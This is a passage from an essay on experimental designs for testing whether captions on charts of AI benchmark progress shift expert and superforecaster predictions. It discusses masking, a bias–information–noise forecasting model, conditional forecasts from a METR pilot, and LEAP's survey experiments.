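The main risk is that participants work out the purpose. By the third chart, an attentive expert will have noticed that the captions alternate between describing results as noise and as new trends, and may ignore them or try to give the answers the organiser seems to want. Neutral captions about data sources or units would help disguise the pattern. The organiser can also analyse each person's first chart separately, as an ordinary two-group experiment, since nobody has seen the alternation by then. If the effect is large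 on the first chart and disappears by the eighth, participants probably worked out the purpose.

Nobody should see the same series under both captions until the main exercise is over, because they would remember their earlier answer.

### What experts know and what masking removes

AI experts would recognise some famous histories. In the ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs, the winning error rate was about 28% in 2010, 26% in 2011, 16% in 2012, 12% in 2013 and 7% in 2014. The drop in 2012 came from the neural network that began the deep learning boom. Most researchers in the field could date the sequence from the numbers alone, and rescaling the chart to hide them would leave its shape visible. The organiser can test the charts on other experts first and discard any charts that many of them identify. It is also useful to ask participants at the end which series they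 recognised, but excluding people based on their answers is riskier, because a caption may have helped some of them recognise the series.

Successful masking also has a drawback, because an AI researcher who looks at an unlabelled line has little more to go on than the students in the urn and sales-forecasting experiments. If captions change the researchers' forecasts, sceptics can reply that experts would have resisted had they known what the line was. A story about a real model, with a company's name attached, might still have changed their forecasts even if the captions don't.

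One compromise is to give experts some context without identifying the chart. A note could say that it shows scores on programming tasks, that repeated tests usually agree within a factor of two, and that the developer of the last system had changed its training method. The organiser could also run the caption test twice, once on masked history and once on the current METR chart, unmasked. The organiser can immediately measure how much the caption shifts forecasts on the current chart. If the effect is smaller when experts can see what they are forecasting, their knowledge presumably protects them from framing.

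The scarcity of past breaks is harder to fix. Adding participants makes the estimate of how much forecasts move more precise, but judging their accuracy depends on how many different outliers the exercise includes and what followed them. Suppose forecasts under the "new trend" caption are closer to the outcome after 60% of outliers. The organiser would need about 194 independent outliers to distinguish that from an even split with 80% power. AI benchmarks have not existed long enough to supply nearly that many, and when one model jumps on ten benchmarks, the jumps are closer to one event than to ten because they are not independent.

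The choice of cases can also determine the result. A collection of famous breakthroughs would favour the "new trend" caption, because series become famous when a jump turns out to last. Researchers can avoid this bias by using all outliers in a database that meet the written rule. Adding series from other technologies, such as the cost of sequencing a genome, would provide more cases but require assuming that breaks in those fields resemble breaks in AI.

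Even if one caption clearly produces the most accurate forecasts four periods ahead, it may not improve forecasts of 2040. Murphy and colleagues cite a finding by Kučinskas and colleagues that participants' short-term accuracy in the tournament was unrelated to their long-term beliefs.

### Separating bias, information and noise

When one caption leads to better scores, the scores alone don't show why. Ville Satopää and colleagues proposed a model in 2021 that divides the error in probability forecasts into three parts. In the model, an event happens if a hidden quantity Z* is above zero. A forecaster picks up an imperfect signal Z and turns it into a probability:

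p = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Z* has a variance of 1. Bias is the average of Z minus the average of Z*. Information, γ, is the covariance of Z and Z*, and measures how closely a person's forecasts track outcomes. Noise is the remaining variance of Z, which is unrelated to outcomes. A forecaster with γ = 0.5 and a signal of zero states a probability of 50%. If a caption adds 0.3 to every signal, that probability rises to 66%.

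A caption could add bias in this way. It could also reduce the information forecasters use, if they read the caption instead of the data, or add noise, if some follow it and others react against it. These problems need different remedies, because averaging many forecasts removes much of the noise but can't replace information that none of the forecasters used.

The same framing effect can appear as bias or as noise, depending on who sees which caption. If everyone reads a caption that raises forecasts by a quarter of a doubling, the effect is a bias. If half read that caption and half read one that lowers forecasts by the same amount, the average doesn't change, and the effect looks like noise unless the analyst knows who read which caption and fits the model to each group separately. In ordinary surveys, where respondents have seen different captions in different newsletters, some apparently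 random disagreement between experts may be due to framing.

Satopää and his colleagues applied the model to a large geopolitical tournament and found that training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together all improved accuracy, in large part by reducing noise. That tournament had hundreds of resolved questions on unrelated subjects. But AI questions share a trend, so one unexpectedly fast year would make almost every forecaster look biased in the same direction.

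### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

Experts don't have to set aside anything they know if they state beforehand how a given result would change their forecast. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in August 2025, in the 18-person pilot described earlier. The forecasts were about a threefold acceleration in "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. To qualify, some two-year period before 2029 would have to bring as large a relative increase as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

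The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants supposed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5. High scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take a day, would have given them little new information, because many already expected AI to reach such scores by 2027. The expert participants thought the acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

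METR treats these figures as only suggestive, which is necessary with a sample of 18 people. Participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, and their written reasons suggest that some interpreted the threefold acceleration differently from others. For unprecedented social effects, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the median superforecaster's forecasts were far below the median expert's, even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

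Conditional answers can at least be checked for consistency. If A is the acceleration and B is success on month-long projects, then

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

If a forecaster gives event A an 8% chance overall and an 18% chance if event B happens, they can consistently give B at most a 44% chance (8/18). An organiser who asks for the probabilities of A, of B, of A if B happens, and of A if B doesn't happen can find such inconsistencies and ask about them before any result is known.

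To test framing, the organiser would randomly choose half the forecasters to see a caption when the result arrives. In January, forecasters might say that they would raise their forecasts by one doubling on average if the next model landed two doublings above the trend. When a model does so, one half reads only the figures, and the other half reads the same figures under the heading "Progress is accelerating". If the first group raises its forecasts by 1.0 doubling and the second by 1.5, the heading added half a doubling, and the second group raised its forecasts by more than forecasters had predicted in January. The January statements also reduce the number of forecasters the organiser needs, as the uncaptioned forecasts did above.

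The exercise needs the group that saw the plain figures as a comparison. Even people in that group may depart from their earlier statements, because real results come with explanations and other people's reactions, and people don't always predict their own responses well. Without that group, an organiser might attribute every departure to the heading. Still, statements made before November would have partly answered Zvi's question about how sensitive forecasters were to the exact points on Anthropic's graph.

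### LEAP's unpublished tests

Repeated surveys are a natural place to run such tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that LEAP may help identify which experts update most appropriately on new evidence. In the spring of 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first survey, and the Institute reports that experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. All of them had been exposed to both new results and commentary during that time, so repeating the question can't by itself separate the effect of the results from the effect of the commentary.

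Murphy and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they had already tested two features of LEAP's surveys, the default values on the interactive screens where people enter forecasts and the order of options within questions. They promised the results in a later report and planned further experiments on the wording and order of questions. The Institute does not appear to have published any of these results, so nobody outside it knows whether, or how much, the defaults moved the forecasts.

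Both tests concern the survey form. A caption test would be a modest addition to LEAP, which already shows its panel historical data, asks for percentiles and pays for accuracy. The organisers would have to finish the test within a single round, because panellists can compare their forecasts with other people's once the Institute publishes the results. They could first try the captions on the 1,400 members of the public to find clear wordings and estimate the spread of forecasts, since the few hundred experts can take the test only once without knowing its design.
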